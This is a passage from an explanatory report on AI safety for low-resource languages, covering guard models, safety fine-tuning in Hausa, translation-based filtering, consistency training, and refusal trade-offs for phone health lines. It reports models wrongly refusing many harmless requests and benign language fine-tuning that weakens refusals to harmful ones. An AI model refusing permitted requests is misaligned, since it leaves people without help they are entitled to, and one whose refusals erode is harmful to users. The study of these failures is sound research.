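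They also trained a guard model small enough to run on modest computers. It performed about as well as ShieldGemma 9B, which is some 30 times larger but averaged an F1 of only 53.1 in these languages. Their third product, a refusal detector, scored above 90, compared with less than 70 for an existing one. That score may be inflated, because the detector reads both the prompt and the answer, and in its training and test data every harmful prompt comes with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer. It could therefore score well by recognising harmful prompts and ignoring the answers. A better test would include harmful prompts that a model had complied with.

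### The Hausa experiment

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples from an English safety collection into Hausa. People then corrected 3,000 of the translations, restoring harmful meanings that the software had softened and replacing Western settings with local ones.

The study used the examples to train Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose poor Hausa had made it look safe. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it on pairs of answers, making the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with Gemini as the judge.

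| Version | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Helpfulness (0–100) | Language quality of refusals (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Imitation, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Imitation, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| With DPO, 3,000 corrected examples | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| With DPO, all 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

All five versions had a refusal rate of 100 per cent on the harmful requests because the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. Imitation taught the model to refuse in readable Hausa but also made it refuse many harmless questions. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples helped, probably because they gave the model more varied Hausa to copy.

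The published examples cast doubt on the paper's claim that DPO made refusals more precise. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, both DPO versions rambled about the shop, much as the untrained model had. The rate of wrongful refusals may therefore have fallen only because the model had gone back to writing nonsense.

The wrongful-refusal figures also do not match the helpfulness scores. A helpful answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point, so a model that refused only 9.6 per cent of harmless requests should have scored at least 45, but the study reports 25.6. If the helpfulness scores are right, every version left at least 48 per cent of harmless requests without even a partial answer.

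A high score also did not mean that an answer was true. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, one version described an organisation that looks after animals. The judge still rated the answer helpful and its language good. A caller who asked about a medicine could also get a fluent but wrong answer.

### Two different uses of translation

A platform with too few examples in a local language can translate each message into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Bell and colleagues at Meta, tested this on real posts in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier had not been trained on similar posts, but in only three of seven when it had.

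Some of translation's 13 wins may come from having more combinations to choose from. But translation also won in 12 of 16 languages when the same multilingual classifier processed both the original posts and the translations.

Translation's advantage shrank as translation quality fell and as the amount of online text in a language decreased. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that translation beats multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The study's closest result to that claim is a win in six of seven such languages, but the win is over Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge, not over a multilingual classifier. In the wider comparison, translation helps least in languages with little text.

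Translation gave the opposite result in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a guard model for Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. An OpenAI model turns each message into a vector, and a small classifier, which takes about a minute to train, labels it. Trained on local comments in Singapore English, the classifier had an F1 of 50.9 on one Tamil test. Adding machine translations of the comments into Malay and Tamil cut this to 23.1. The final version used the local comments and some public English texts, with no translated data, and scored about 66.5.

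These findings concern different uses of translation. In the Meta study, the classifier had learned from genuine English posts, and software translated each new message before the check. A bad translation could cause a wrong decision about that message but did not change the classifier. In Singapore, the translations were the training data. If the software turned an insult into a polite remark and the remark kept the label "harmful", the classifier learned to treat polite Tamil as harmful. That error could affect its decisions on every Tamil message, even though the finished system does not translate anything.

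Translating first requires a translator that works on every message, while a system like LionGuard 2 needs a model that can already turn the language into useful vectors. LionGuard 2 performed poorly even in Tamil, which has a long literature. On 108 Tamil test cases written by native speakers, 72 of them harmful, it classified 40.7 per cent correctly, whereas labelling every case harmful would have been right 67 per cent of the time.

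### Carrying English safety training across languages

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes multilingual consistency training, which needs translated requests but no safe answers in the new language. The method trains a model to refuse harmful requests in English while making its internal representations of the same request more alike across languages. If the model represents "Where can I buy cocaine?" the same way in Swahili and English, it should refuse both.

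For each request, the method takes one vector per language from the model, scales it to a length of 1 and places the vectors side by side in a matrix. The matrix has singular values, σ₁ to σₘ for m languages, which measure how strongly the vectors lie along different directions. If all the vectors point the same way, σ₁ is large and the rest are zero. The training minimises the sum of two penalties:

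total loss = English safety loss + λ × consistency loss

consistency loss = −log[exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + … + exp(σₘ/τ))]

Here λ sets the weight of the consistency penalty, and τ sets how sharply the penalty favours a single direction. With two languages and τ = 1, the loss is 0.22 when the vectors point the same way (singular values 1.41 and 0) and 0.69 when they are at right angles (singular values 1 and 1). Training lowers the loss by turning the vectors towards each other.

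The table gives the percentage of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B on held-out requests.

| Language | Untrained | English safety training only | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |

After consistency training, harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 30.8 to 0.6 per cent in Swahili and from 10.2 to 0.3 per cent in Javanese, which the training did not include. Before training, only 6 per cent of the model's Swahili answers were safe on the first test, yet only 31 per cent were harmful on MultiJail. The requests differ, and the first test may also count confused answers as unsafe. Some of the improvement on that test could therefore come from clearer answers.

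The training barely changed Qwen's general knowledge in English. Its average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while Gemma-2-9B's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. The main experiments did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the training's effect on wrongful refusals is unknown.

The method also assumes that the model understands some of the new language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* traces weak refusals to overlap between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. Moving the representation of a Kurdish prompt towards that of its English version can help, but only if the model can tell one Kurdish prompt from another.

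### Learning a language can weaken refusals

A model that learns a new language may become less safe even if its new training data are harmless. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, trained a Llama 3 model on ordinary instructions and answers in Newari, a language of Nepal with very little text online. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to 44 of 100 harmful requests in Newari and 32 in English. When the training data also included translations between the two languages, the figures rose to 49 in Newari and 44 in English.

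The original model did not recognise Newari, so some of the harmful answers it gave in Newari after training reflect a new ability to answer. The English results are better evidence that refusals weakened, because the model already understood English, yet its harmful answers rose from 32 to 44 when the training included translations. The main results do not include the original model, so they do not show how much safety the Newari training removed in total. The effect also appeared in a closed OpenAI model. After training on just 4,000 harmless examples in a language new to it, that model gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of requests in that language and 7 per cent in English.

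This matters to local developers, who often adapt an open model because commercial ones handle their language badly. They should repeat the safety tests after adapting a model, in English as well as the new language, and could mix safety examples into the training data. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe a method that copies the layers most important for safety from a well-aligned model into one specialised in a low-resource language. The method requires no further training and made models safer on MultiJail.

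### Counting wrongful refusals

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, in 60 languages. To create matching pairs of requests, they replaced the dangerous words in an English request with a gap, translated the rest and filled the gap with either harmful or harmless words. The gap also made a translation model less likely to refuse the sentence. They report that training on such pairs improved resistance to attacks and reduced wrongful refusals.

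GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4 per cent of the translated requests but refused 31.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Between two versions of Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, harmful answers fell from 10.1 to 1.9 per cent while wrongful refusals rose from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B avoided this trade-off on the same test, with 0.4 per cent harmful answers and 3.5 per cent wrongful refusals. The true rates of wrongful refusal are probably lower, because human reviewers agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65 per cent of the cases they checked.

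Speakers of smaller languages may get more of these refusals. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, it failed to assess 10.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in African languages, compared with 3.4 per cent in English.

Suppose that a health line receives 10,000 calls, 50 of them harmful. A cautious model refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 25 per cent of the harmless ones, while a more relaxed one refuses 80 and 5 per cent. Choosing the cautious model has these effects:

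extra harmful requests refused = 50 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 7.5

extra harmless requests refused = 9,950 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 1,990

The line turns away about 265 more innocent callers for each additional harmful request it refuses. That might be acceptable if the harmful requests were about making weapons, but not if most were about things people could easily learn elsewhere. An innocent caller who gets no answer about a sick child may also come to harm.

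### Restricting the service

Refusals do little to prevent wrong answers to innocent questions, and neither do filters like LionGuard 2, which Singapore's government uses to check both requests and answers. A service can reduce this risk by limiting what it does.

A phone line that offers only weather forecasts and market prices gives a model few chances to recommend a poison. But the limit must be built into the system, for instance by giving the model access only to that information. Telling a general chatbot to discuss nothing else relies on the same training that failed in the tests above. Narrow services also disappoint callers who need other help, such as a farmer who asks the weather line about a sick goat because there is no other number to call.

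Pre-approved answers let a system cover more topics. A nurse or vet checks each answer, a speaker of the language records it, and the software only chooses which recording to play. The software cannot make up a dose, but it can choose the wrong recording, as when speech recognition transcribes "mushroom" as "mosquitoes". Each recording could begin by naming its subject, so that a caller who asked about mushrooms would notice the mistake at once. Recorded answers suit common questions better than unusual ones, and someone must update them when the advice changes.

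Unusual or urgent questions can go to a person. If a phone line receives 2,000 calls a day and passes 5 per cent to staff, at six minutes each, those calls take ten hours of staff time a day. A large service can staff this, but a language with a thousand speakers may have no nurse among them. An interpreter could join the call, or the caller could leave a message and wait for a reply. Neither is much use if a child swallows insecticide in the middle of the night, so the line should also play recorded first-aid advice immediately.

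A service can also decline languages that it handles badly, which is safer than guessing. Its software needs a "none of these" option when it identifies a language, so that it does not treat Khasi as Malay. The service also needs a recorded message in each local language that tells callers where else to go, because many of them would not understand an apology in English.

Refusing to serve a language protects the company more reliably than it protects the caller. People who are turned away may use a second language in which they cannot describe a symptom precisely, ask a child to interpret a private question, or try a general chatbot with no safeguards for their language. A fairer policy would depend on the risk of the topic. A service could offer prices and forecasts in a language it handles moderately well, but leave questions about medicines and pesticides to approved recordings and people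 until native speakers have tested the model's answers.

### Remedies that could work from speech alone

None of the training methods above has a published test on spoken requests, so the first three rows of the table are proposals.

| Remedy | What it would need without writing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Local safety examples | Recorded requests and recorded good answers | The model must already understand and speak the language |
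| Consistency training | Recorded requests, each paired with a version in a major language | The model must already understand some of the language |
| Translating first | Many recordings paired with translations, to train a speech translator | Few such recordings exist, and errors can hide a threat |
| Approved answers | Recorded answers, with a keypad menu or a few spoken keywords | Only common questions have an answer |
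| Handover to a person | Staff or interpreters who speak the language | Cost, opening hours and privacy |
| Declining the language | Software that can recognise an unknown language, and a recorded message | Callers lose access |

Consistency training is the most promising of the first three methods for an unwritten language, because it needs no recorded refusals. The spoken Swahili translations proposed for testing assistants in Hadza could also serve as training pairs. In principle, a speech-native model could learn to represent a Hadza request like its Swahili version, without anyone transcribing either one. But all the languages in the published experiments had a written form, and Hadza would give the model far less to build on. The training could also weaken the model's refusals in Swahili, so developers would have to test both languages before release.

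A phone service that plays approved recordings could work in Hadza now. Callers could press a number to choose a topic, or the software could detect a few spoken keywords with the sound-based search that researchers have tried on Kenyan radio. That search produced many false alarms, so a keypad would be safer at first. A keypad would also let the service reach people before any model works in their language.
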